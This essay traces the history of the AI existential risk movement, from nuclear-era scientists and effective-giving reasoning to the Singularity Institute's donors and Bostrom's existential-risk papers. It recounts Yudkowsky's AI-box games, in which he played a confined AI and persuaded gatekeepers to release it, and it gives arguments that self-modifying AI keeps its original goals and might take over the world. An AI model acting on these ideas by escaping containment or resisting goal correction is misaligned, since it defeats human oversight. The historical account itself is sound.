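# The origins of the AI existential risk movement and its case to philanthropists

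## Existential risk and the search for the best use of a donation

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Around the year 2000, a handful of futurists and philosophers began to argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and that preventing the disaster is among the best uses of a donation. The researchers, institutes and wealthy donors who have since taken up that argument make up the AI existential risk movement, though they do not all share one philosophy.

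The claim that donors should fund work to reduce AI risk needs as much defending as the claim that the risk exists. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and still think that a dollar does more good in a malaria clinic. To answer this objection, the movement drew on scientists' campaigns against human extinction and on efforts to work out which donations help people most, two traditions that had had little to do with each other.

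### Scientists against catastrophe

In 1945, Manhattan Project scientists at the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about the weapon they had helped build. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for its cover in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. In 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, the Bulletin set this "Doomsday Clock" at two minutes to midnight, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017).

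Fundraising started almost at once. In May 1946 Albert Einstein telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000 for public education about the atom, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*. By November his Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists was seeking $1,000,000 to publicise six statements, including that there was no military defence against atomic bombs and that a war would surely destroy civilisation. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed all six in full. Einstein (1947) then wrote to possible donors, citing the scientists' "inescapable responsibility" and asking them to contribute towards the million. He did not estimate how much safer the money would make people or compare the campaign with anything else they might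 fund.

Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto in 1955 warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They wanted scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. According to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay if the meeting took place in his birthplace, Pugwash in Canada. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in 1957. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a history on the Nobel Prize's website, describes Eaton's continuing support as crucial. The arrangement was not always comfortable, and Eaton ran other meetings at Pugwash under the same name. *Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* (2023) treats the conferences as a contest between Eaton's ideas about internationalism and those of the scientists who ran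 them.

Environmental writers also warned of slower disasters. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) ranked chemical contamination alongside nuclear war as the central problem of the age. In 1972 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used models of the world economy to argue that existing trends would hit physical limits within a century. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail and people far from any explosion starve. Before the journal *Science* published the study, Sagan presented its argument, including the possibility of extinction, in the popular magazine *Parade*. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, judge that the publicity had an effect, and cite Mikhail Gorbachev's remark to Ronald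 Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation.

In 2003 the British cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, a book about such dangers, including biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI and high-energy physics experiments. Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about 50%. Beard and Torres think the number has little scientific value, and it is hard to see what evidence he could have based it on, but it drew attention to the subject. Rees also considered every danger together, whereas the atomic scientists had considered only one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had done the same a year earlier, in the paper that gave existential risk its standard definition.

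### The intelligence explosion

The idea that a machine could design a better machine set AI apart from the other items on Rees's list, and it was already forty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, sketched it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined that engineers might build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but that one with the infant Newton's would cost only slightly more than the baby's. If people educated this last machine, taught it how it was built, and asked it to design a larger and more economical one, science would advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

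Three years later, Good condensed the idea into a few lines, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reproduces. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

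Most of this follows from the definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the improvements will continue or come quickly, since each redesign might be harder than the one before. Good knew this, having acknowledged in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought that unlikely. Burden et al. class the argument among speculations that, at the time, had no formal framework or observations to support them.

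Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reversed his view only in old age. In a 1998 biographical note, which the filmmaker James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. The writer Vernor Vinge had by then taken up the idea in a 1993 essay on the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change, and had named the physical extinction of the human race as a possible result. Rees, who gave civilisation even odds of survival, placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

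### What a life costs

The other tradition starts with famine relief. In November 1971, some nine million refugees from East Bengal needed aid, and rich countries were sending a fraction of what would keep them alive. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people who could afford to give and did not were acting wrongly. His first premise was that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His second was that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. He also offered a weaker version of the second premise, in which the duty applies only if the thing is very bad and the sacrifice has no moral significance. Singer thought the weaker version was enough for his argument. It covers his example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a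 shallow pond and ought to wade in, even if that means getting muddy clothes.

Anyone who accepts that much will find it hard to reject the rest of Singer's argument. He argues that distance doesn't excuse people from giving, because relief workers can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as to someone on the next block. Other people's inaction doesn't excuse them either. Singer imagines a donor who reasons that if everybody in similar circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for all the refugees, so nobody owes more than £5. But other people are not all giving £5, so a sixth pound will still relieve suffering. If they were giving generously, that pound would do less good and the obligation to give it would be weaker. Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that spending the money on fashionable clothes instead is wrong.

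Some people found this too drastic. Singer replied that how people actually judge each other has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Others hold that our only duty is to do no harm. *Peter Singer, Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an online guide to the essay, uses Singer's pond example to test whether they really believe it is fine to watch a child drown.

A reader persuaded by this argument still does not know where to donate. In Singer's pond example, the rescue seems certain and its cost is known, but charities can seldom offer either. Singer illustrated the problem with bed nets in a later book, in a passage that GiveWell (2017) quotes at length. The campaign Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 net can save a life, but most children who receive a net would have survived without one. The economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated that every hundred nets save one child a year and that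 a net lasts five years, so $1,000 saves five children, at $200 each. Even that estimate is uncertain, because nobody knew how many of the delivered nets were hung over beds.

In 2006 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two young men in finance, tried with six friends to find out where they should donate. Charities sent them marketing material, and private foundations, which might have known more, refused to share their findings, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. The pair therefore left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began doing the research full-time as GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Singer, writing in the Taipei Times (2008), called GiveWell's potential revolutionary. Charities were usually judged by the share of their budget spent on administration, but that figure came from forms that nobody checked, and a charity that cut its expert staff to improve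 it might end up paying for projects that fail.

GiveWell (2007) announced its first research on saving lives in Africa that December. It had invited 107 organisations to apply, and 59 did. GiveWell's *Overview* gave first place to Population Services International, which distributes condoms and bed nets, at roughly $650 to $1,000 per life saved. Partners in Health, which runs clinics and hospitals, came second at around $3,500, but GiveWell described it as the "lowest-risk" choice because its model was so tangible. A cautious donor could therefore pay several times as much per life for more confidence that the donation was saving lives.

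GiveWell called its own estimates extremely rough and used them only to spot large differences. This caution was wise, because in 2011 its staff examined a published estimate they had relied on and found it wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell has done its own calculations since then, and using 2021 figures it estimated the cost of saving a life through its top charities at $3,500 to $5,500.

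### A sure thing and a long shot

Suppose a donor has $5,000. A health charity will certainly save one life with it. Another project has a one in a million chance of saving ten million people, and will otherwise achieve nothing.

The standard way to compare the two is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. GiveWell reasoned like this from the start. GiveWell's *What a “life saved” means*, a blog post from December 2007, estimated that an African child who reaches the age of five has about a 50% chance of living to sixty, so that saving two such children gives one person, "in expectation", a full life. For the donor with $5,000 the sums are:

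- Health charity: 1 × 1 life = 1 life
- Long shot: (1/1,000,000 × 10,000,000 lives) + (999,999/1,000,000 × 0 lives) = 10 lives

The long shot wins by ten to one. It costs $500 per expected life, against $5,000.

There is a decent case for choosing the donation with the highest expected value. Few people would choose a drug certain to cure one patient over a drug with an even chance of curing twenty, and it is hard to say at what odds this reasoning should stop. A commenter on GiveWell's post raised the issue by asking whether, if Herod had ordered the killing of every baby boy in a city, saving one of them from drowning would be nearly worthless. An unsigned reply, which called GiveWell's method "our approach", said yes, and added that saving drowning babies would be a waste of time and resources compared with even a low probability of killing Herod.

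Many people recoil from this even when they understand the arithmetic, because the long shot will almost certainly save nobody, while the child helped by the health charity will live. Such gambles average out over many tries, but very slowly. A foundation that spent $5 billion on a million independent long shots would still face a 37% chance that every one of them failed.

The probability is a bigger worry. Nobody can measure a one in a million chance of something that has never happened, so someone has to guess it, with more or less care. If the true chance is one in a hundred million, the long shot saves an expected tenth of a life, and the health charity is clearly the better choice. GiveWell found a hundredfold error in a published figure for an existing health programme, where there were at least patients to count. A fundraiser can also always answer doubts about the probability by claiming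 a larger payoff.

Both sums also assume that the $5,000 makes the difference. Economists and donors call the next dollar given the marginal donation, and judge it by what it adds to what would have happened without it. If another donor would have paid for the nets anyway, the gift saves no one. If the long-shot project already has millions in the bank, the donor needs to know whether another $5,000 raises its chance of success by one in a million, rather than how likely it is to succeed overall. Singer's point about the sixth pound uses the same reasoning. GiveWell tried from its first report to pick charities that needed more money and could use it.

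A cause area is a broad problem, such as health in poor countries or the prevention of catastrophes, that a donor chooses before choosing whom to fund. In 2012 GiveWell observed that most foundations make this choice "from the heart" and save their hard questions for later, and guessed that it accounts for most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, made finding the most promising causes the main goal of GiveWell's new research arm. GiveWell had begun by comparing individual charities, such as those distributing bed nets, and was now prepared, in principle, to compare that work with reducing existential risk.

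### People who do not exist yet

The ten million people in the example are alive and in danger. Suppose instead that they will be born only if the long shot succeeds. On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it, so ten million additional happy lives are an enormous good. On a person-affecting view, an act does good by making people better off, and creating extra happy people is not a good in itself. Beard and Torres trace the total view to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who saw that it makes human extinction the greatest crime conceivable. For the person-affecting view, they quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that a utilitarian wants people to be happy but is "neutral about making happy people".

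Singer pointed out that his principle requires people only to prevent what is bad, not to promote what is good. A reader can therefore accept his whole argument about the pond and still feel no duty towards people who will never exist.

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so it is a catastrophe whether donors count only living people or, on the total view, future people too. But their view affects how much they should pay to avoid it. About eight billion people are alive now. Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion more could follow if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth, and Bostrom later arrived at far larger numbers by including people who could live around other stars. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is therefore worth 8,000 lives to a donor who counts only the living, and about 500 million to one who accepts the total view and Sagan's figure. At $5,000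 a life, the first donor should be willing to pay up to $40 million for that reduction, and the second up to $2.5 trillion.

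## The Singularity Institute and its first donors, 2000 to 2011

The Singularity Institute, the first organisation to raise money to reduce the danger of AI, began as an attempt to build AI sooner. Its founders were transhumanists, people who hope that technology will free human beings from the limits of their bodies and minds. Many transhumanists of the 1990s knew each other from an email list for "Extropians", the followers of a Californian group. They looked forward to building machines atom by atom with nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, which they called "uploading", and living forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught American who joined the list as a teenager, took the prospect of living forever seriously. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun.

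Some people found these hopes unattractive. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil told a nanotechnology conference that people would merge with machines, a graduate student called this "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history". Much of the audience giggled at the student. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a page of nanotechnology news, includes a Wired News account of the exchange.

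Yudkowsky soon ran mailing lists of his own. One, SL4, opened in February 2000 for people who were no longer startled by superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised to rank ideas about the future by how alarming they are. He wrote that an idea one level beyond what listeners are used to makes them enthusiastic, while an idea four levels beyond can get the speaker burned at the stake.

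### A race against nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky, then twenty, sent three of these lists *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a long document about how to bring about superintelligence. It used "Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human mind. He thought that AI was the most likely way to get there and that nanotechnology was the most likely thing to wipe out the human race first, so in his view AI had to be developed before nanotechnology. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005.

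Yudkowsky planned to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. The plan aimed to bring about the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. Yudkowsky proposed first creating a new programming language, then a free AI toolkit that businesses would adopt to cut the cost of writing software, and finally the seed AI. He said the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground, if governments tried to regulate it. He also proposed a nonprofit to fund the work. He thought foundations might support it at first, and hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would do so later. He did not count on middle-class donors, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors.

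The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000, but sources disagree about the day and the founders. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of that year's Wikipedia article on the institute, gives the date as 22 July, and Burden et al. name Yudkowsky as the only founder. The institute's own "About" page, quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, states that Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel incorporated it on 27 July. Its first tax return confirms only the month. The institute's own account is the better evidence, and its list of founders matters because the Atkinses (Stoeckel later took the name) put up the first money. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list.

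The institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In September 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that he expected the whole project to cost less than a typical large corporation had spent on the Y2K computer bug, but added that he "could be big-time wrong". When the institute won tax-exempt status in April 2001, which made donations deductible, it announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

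Someone on the lists saw that this might put people off. The January 2002 post *Re: WTA Mission Statement* recommended telling newcomers that humanity would be able to create smarter-than-human intelligence within a few decades, and that an event this large deserved a nonprofit. They could then assume that IBM or the US government would build it.

### What the machine would want

The January 2000 plan ended with an AI clever enough to "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky was willing to leave that decision to the AI because he assumed that a mind so much more intelligent than ours would see what was right and do it. Sometime between 2000 and 2003, by Timelines' dating, he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the rest of the institute's change of direction came from this realisation.

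In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argued that an AI will care about people only if its designers make it do so. People are selfish and vengeful because those traits helped their ancestors survive and breed. An engineered machine has no such ancestry, so it has no reason to resent its makers and rebel, as machines do in films. It also has no reason to be kind, because sympathy comes from human evolution too.

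Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a system that makes plans in the real world and whose actions reliably benefit people and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. The last condition rules out limiting an AI's intelligence, feeding it false beliefs or locking it up, because these might keep it harmless for a while but will fail if it keeps improving. In 2002 he used a game to try to show that locking an AI up would not work. He played an AI confined to a computer, a volunteer played its gatekeeper, and they talked by text. He persuaded two volunteers that year, and a third in 2005, to let him out. He kept the conversations secret, so the games prove little more than that people who had been sure they would refuse could change their minds.

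Even so, Yudkowsky was hopeful in the 2001 document. He considered a sceptic's example in which someone asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. He replied that everybody who hears the story knows this would be unfriendly, so it should be possible to build an AI that understands this too. He expected a project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the AI's intelligence as on making it Friendly.

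He later disowned this confidence. On his website, Yudkowsky called all his work up to 2002 "completely obsolete" and summarised an argument that makes the problem look much harder. A mind able to rewrite itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with, because it judges any proposed change by its present goals. A machine whose goal is to make as much steel as possible, for example, can predict that changing that goal would mean less steel. Mistakes in its original goals would therefore not correct themselves as the machine grew wiser. If one such mind got far enough ahead of everyone else, its original goals might determine the future of life on Earth.

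In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI's goal should be to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agree. He called this idea "collective volition", and later "coherent extrapolated volition". Burden et al. point out that he did not settle how much agreement would be enough.

Yudkowsky's fullest statement for outsiders was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he wrote in 2005 for a book on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. He warned readers against imagining an AI as a kind of person. Human minds, he argued, are a tiny cluster among all the minds that are physically possible, so our experience of clever people tells us little about how clever machines would behave. An AI could kill people without hating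 them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This had been a sceptic's example in 2001, but Yudkowsky now expected it from a superintelligence whose designers had not solved the problem. The "positive factor" in the title was that a Friendly superintelligence could protect people from all the other dangers.

The argument gives a good reason not to assume that intelligence brings benevolence, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and in 2008 nobody had a machine on which to test it. That winter the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online and doubted a different step, that one project could leap ahead of the rest of the world. He expected many groups to improve AI gradually while trading ideas and parts. If he was right, no single machine's goals would decide everything, and donors had less reason to expect one small institute to have a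 decisive influence.

Histories also disagree about when the institute turned from building AI to preventing disaster. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of a later Wikipedia article, dates the turn to 2005, while Burden et al. think the date is unclear. The institute's documents support Burden et al. As early as May 2004, its director, Emerson (2004), announced in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* that it would not start any project that might pose an existential risk "until it has been proven" good for all humanity. The same bulletin advertised for programmers to build the world's first general AI and described the design as close to completion. In 2008 the institute was still helping to pay for OpenCog, an attempt at general AI led by its research director, Ben Goertzel. Goertzel stepped down in 2010 and that October published an essay, "The Singularity Institute's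 Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The purpose on the institute's tax forms did not include improving the chance of "humanity surviving future technological advances" until 2010.

### Bill Joy's alternative

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed another response to the same fears in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group could make them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, which he called "relinquishment". He argued that the United States had already done this when it abandoned biological weapons.

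Yudkowsky rejected this. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign, and "selective support" for some projects over others with a plus. He thought that society never stands still, and that people who flinch from one danger may run into a larger one. Suppose a plan to give up a technology has a 5% chance of removing all risk, and otherwise leaves a 90% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the alternative is to go ahead carefully and accept a 20% risk. The sums are:

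- Give up the technology: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% risk
- Go ahead carefully: 1.00 × 0.20 = 20% risk

Yudkowsky feared that people would choose the first anyway, because it offers some hope of complete safety. But the percentages are only an illustration, and someone who thinks that relinquishment has a 50% chance of success, and that acting "carefully" still carries a 60% risk, will get the opposite answer from the same method.

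His case for putting AI first was more substantial. He argued that a Friendly AI could help people handle nanotechnology, whereas safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. Computers were also getting faster every year, which reduced the insight researchers needed to build an AI but not the insight they needed to make it Friendly. Eventually "any good hacker" might build an AI, or somebody might do it by accident. If cautious people stopped work, they would leave the field to others as it became easier to build an AI carelessly.

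Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to fund research on Friendliness early. The argument is a weaker reason to build the AI as well, and it assumes that governments could not restrain both the chip industry and the researchers. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter made the related point that a plan needing everybody's consent fails if one group defects, while some tasks need only enough talent, will and money in one place. This was an argument against Joy's proposal, and it also described what a donor to the Singularity Institute might hope to fund. In 2023, when the most capable AI belonged to companies with billions to spend, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

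### Small gifts, then Peter Thiel

The institute asked for money in small amounts at first. In October 2002 it added a page called "Why Small Donations Matter" to its website, and Yudkowsky (2002) announced it on the Extropians list in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*. List members had been arguing about their own finances that spring. In *Re: Immortality and Personal Finance*, one of them conceded that people who cannot influence existential risks, or who count only the lives that presently exist, should plan for themselves and those around them, but said others should ask whether they had enough "leverage" on the Singularity to outweigh the good they could do close to home. Choosing between a health charity and a long shot involves the same comparison, though nobody in the exchange estimated the leverage.

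Emerson's bulletin of May 2004 shows how few people had made that choice. He thanked everyone who had given in March and April. Five people had promised monthly gifts, three of them $10 each. Two others had sent $200, Mikko Rauhala had given $1,200, and Edwin Evans had given $7,000. The listed gifts came to about $9,000, more than three-quarters of it from Evans. Emerson called the institute a "rare opportunity for rational philanthropy" because greater intelligence would make every other humanitarian problem easier to solve, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. The immediate need was $10,000 in matching funds towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and the appeal eventually raised $35,000. The next year, in its notice *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, the institute offered supporters a signed copy of Kurzweil's new book for $200.

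Brandon Reinhart, who was wondering whether to donate, examined the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published his findings in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He reported that the institute ended 2004 with a balance of about $32,000. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. Donations rose sharply in 2006 because of a handful of large donors.

The institute's most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. The institute had moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in February 2005, where dozens of its supporters already lived. That December, Thiel offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000, and by February 2006 they had given enough to claim the full amount. He joined the institute's board of advisors that month. A match like this doubles a donation only if the matching donor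 would otherwise have kept the money, and Thiel's later gifts suggest that he might well have given it anyway.

In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. liveforever.club's short profile *thiel foundation* credits Thiel with half of a $400,000 matching fund that May, or $200,000. Reinhart's figure of $125,000 comes from the tax filings and is the safer one for what the institute received in 2007, though Thiel may have paid the rest of a pledge in another year. As Yudkowsky had forecast in 2000, Silicon Valley wealth was paying for the institute, and a few people supplied most of it.

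This made the institute fragile. In 2008 it spent more than it took in. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered an embezzlement, and the institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. It pressed criminal charges and gave board members online access to its bank accounts. One reader of Reinhart's article found it "totally embarrassing" that people who meant to protect humanity from existential risk had not protected themselves from such an ordinary crime. He added that anyone who believed the institute was making humanity safer had to count the theft as an increase in existential risk. Another commenter reported that the board had largely changed and now consisted of Yudkowsky, the institute's president Michael Vassar and a majority of three recent major donors.

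Reinhart found fewer small donors than he had expected, and the conference, which he had expected to lose money, did not. The institute had less than a year's expenses in the bank, and he advised it to find more supporters and tell them more about its researchers' work. He also asked how donors could ever check the value of its core research. He had no answer, but he decided to give more than he had planned. GiveWell's staff asked the institute similar questions in 2011 and were harder to satisfy.

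In December 2010 a new large donor, Jaan Tallinn, joined Edwin Evans in offering to match gifts up to $125,000. Tallinn was one of the engineers who built Skype, and Evans had given $7,000 in 2004. The institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists ten contributors, including Evans, Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation, who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000, out of 4,488 donors in all.

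### How readers became donors

Yudkowsky had concluded by April 2003 that the project needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to attract them by writing a book about how to think. He ended up publishing the material as a long series of blog essays, known as the Sequences, on probability, evidence and errors in reasoning. The essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved them to LessWrong, a new site where readers could also post, and he finished the series that April.

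Only some of the essays were about AI, but they prepared readers for the subject, as they were meant to. Someone who has spent months learning that intuition handles large numbers badly, and that an absurd-sounding argument can be right, will listen to the case for AI risk for longer than most people would. In its report on 2009, the institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment and noted that many of its visiting fellows had first found the institute there. It also valued the site as an introduction to "optimal philanthropy". Yudkowsky reached another audience from February 2010 with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which the boy wizard applies the scientific method to magic. Several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it through the story.

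The blogs also brought the institute to the attention of charity evaluators. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) responded to readers who had asked whether they should donate. Its author knew about the issue only from the two blogs and a conversation with Vassar, but was drawn to a community with so many people who thought analytically about how to do the most good. This made sense, since GiveWell had been trying to do the same for health charities. The institute was therefore winning over people who already reasoned as it did. That made agreement among LessWrong's readers weaker evidence for the argument than agreement among AI researchers, few of whom had shown much interest.

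To reach researchers and the press, the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006, with Thiel and Kurzweil as partners, and repeated it every year from 2007 to 2012. The announcement of *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* offered tickets at $50, although Reinhart believed that admission was free until 2008. Thiel was to be master of ceremonies, and Emerson spoke in the announcement of a "crucial window of opportunity" in which people had "temporary but powerful leverage" over how AI would turn out. The 2007 summit cost about $100,000. The 2010 summit made a surplus, and an invitation that the Lifeboat Foundation (2010) posted described the ticket as a tax-deductible donation, almost all of which would support the institute's research.

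The Summits attracted reporters and paid for themselves, but the talks covered all of future technology, and much of the audience came because they were enthusiastic about it. When the institute sold the Summit in 2012, one supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale and wrote that the event had always been "off-topic".

The institute's largest effect on AI may have been an unplanned one, helping DeepMind find an investor. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had written about the dangers of superintelligence, both spoke at the San Francisco Summit in August 2010. They were starting DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI, and they needed an investor who would not be put off by the idea. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house, where Hassabis talked to him about chess and saved the pitch for a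 later meeting. Thiel then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, more than the roughly $1.6 million his foundation gave the Singularity Institute in total.

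## Nick Bostrom's argument and the Future of Humanity Institute, 2002 to 2013

The Singularity Institute found donors before anyone had fully explained why reducing existential risk should come ahead of other good causes. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied that argument. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom had also trained in physics and computational neuroscience, belonged to the same Extropians mailing list as Yudkowsky, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

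### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A life sentence in prison ruins one person's life for good, and a genocide destroys one people. A world war fought with conventional weapons would harm everyone, but humanity could eventually recover from it. An existential risk threatens everyone and allows no recovery. In Bostrom's definition, the bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such disasters into four classes, with names that play on T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends:

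- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: people survive but can never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours.
- Shrieks: a posthuman world arises, but it achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value.

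Bostrom thought superintelligence could cause either a bang, meaning sudden extinction, or a shriek, meaning a future that achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. Engineered viruses and asteroids ranked lower. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence was a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's more hopeful 2001 discussion. A superintelligence could cause a shriek by taking over the world and carrying out mistaken goals, or by serving only the few people who controlled it.

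AI was therefore one danger among some twenty, and Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early, for Yudkowsky's reason that it would help people survive nanotechnology.

The definition of a crunch shows how strongly transhumanism influenced the paper. Under that definition, it is an existential disaster if people live contentedly on Earth for as long as the planet lasts but never become posthuman. Beard and Torres place the paper in a first "wave" of research built on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Donors who do not share that worldview can still agree that extinction would be terrible, but they have less reason to care about the other outcomes on the paper's list.

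Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and showed no calculation. He thought that even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention, and that people have to act on their best estimate, whatever later turns out to be true. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know this was impossible.

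He also gave reasons to expect that too few people would work on the problem. Humanity can't learn from its own extinction by trial and error, and markets will supply too little safety because it benefits even those who don't pay for it. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. In a footnote he wrote that a million dollars could make a vast difference to this research, while the same sum spent on world peace would make little difference. This is an early form of the argument from neglectedness, which holds that money achieves more where few others are spending it.

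Bostrom offered donors and everyone else a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with choosing the action with the best worst case. Because people can never rule out extinction, it is always the worst case, so that rule would favour enjoying the present as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok directs effort towards survival instead. But it treats futures with and without mass poverty as equally okay, provided that humanity keeps its long-term potential, so it makes sense only if that potential matters enormously. The paper's acknowledgements thank Peter Singer and Brian Atkins, who had helped to fund the Singularity Institute's start.

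### Astronomical waste

In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second war many times worse because it would also prevent all later generations from existing (David Thorstad, *High risk, low reward*). In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom tried to estimate how many people those generations might contain.

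He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly 10¹³ stars (ten trillion), and he supposed that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people (ten billion). If each person lives for a century, the sums are:

- People alive at one time: 10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ people
- Lives lost for each second that settlement is delayed: 10²³ lives per century ÷ 3.2 billion seconds per century = about 3 × 10¹³ lives

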